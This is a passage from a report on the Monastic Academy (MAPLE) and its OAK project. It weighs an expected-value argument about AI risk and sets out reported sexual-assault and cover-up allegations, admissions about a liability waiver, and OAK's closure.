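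Suppose, using invented numbers, that MAPLE's training has a 1 in 10 chance of producing unusually trustworthy people, that they then have a 1 in 100 chance of gaining real influence over AI, and that this influence has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing human extinction. The overall chance is 1 in 10,000, which, with about eight billion people alive, is worth 800,000 lives on average. That would seem to excuse almost anything that happens in a small monastery. But nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million, which would be worth only 800 lives. The calculation also ignores the chance that MAPLE makes things worse, and what the same money and people could achieve elsewhere. Another commenter said the stakes are just as much a reason to take extra care of people who want to save the world. Herschel conceded that the charge might have exposed a hole in the argument.

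### What happened at OAK

The most serious public allegation concerns OAK, the project that SFF chose. In *An Open Letter to the Monastic Academy and community members*, published in December 2021, a former apprentice alleged that OAK's executive director had sexually assaulted her in late 2020 and that the organisation had covered it up. She also said she knew of other accounts of negligence and abuse going back ten years.

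In *Gracefully correcting uncalibrated shame*, the former director acknowledged a sexual or romantic involvement with the apprentice that broke a monastic agreement. In response to the charge of a cover-up, the former director described telling the community and apologising, after which Forall informed the internal leadership. Hubbard, whom MAPLE had sent to California to help manage the situation, supports the apprentice's account. Hubbard admits getting her to sign a five-page liability waiver without reading it, by choosing a moment when she was happy and in a hurry, and says that OAK's leaders and Forall guided the plan. Hubbard had nothing to gain from this admission, so it is fairly strong evidence that OAK was trying to protect itself.

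By the time of the letter, OAK had been more or less closed for about a year, according to someone familiar with MAPLE's plans. Its teacher had left, and its director had lost his position. So OAK probably stopped operating about a year after SFF recommended the grant. The closure could explain why OAK was missing from SFF's rounds from 2021 onwards, but not from both rounds in 2020.

SFF's Recommenders could not have known about these events in 2019, and most of the prominent public criticism came later. In 2021 the writer Aella published a post in which, by Herschel's summary, she asked whether MAPLE might be bad. A month later she published another saying it was probably fine. By 2025 a writer called Sasha had published a post with stories of harm at MAPLE, and the former director of admissions broadly agreed with it. Herschel complained about three unnamed public critics but specifically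 said that Habryka was not one of them.
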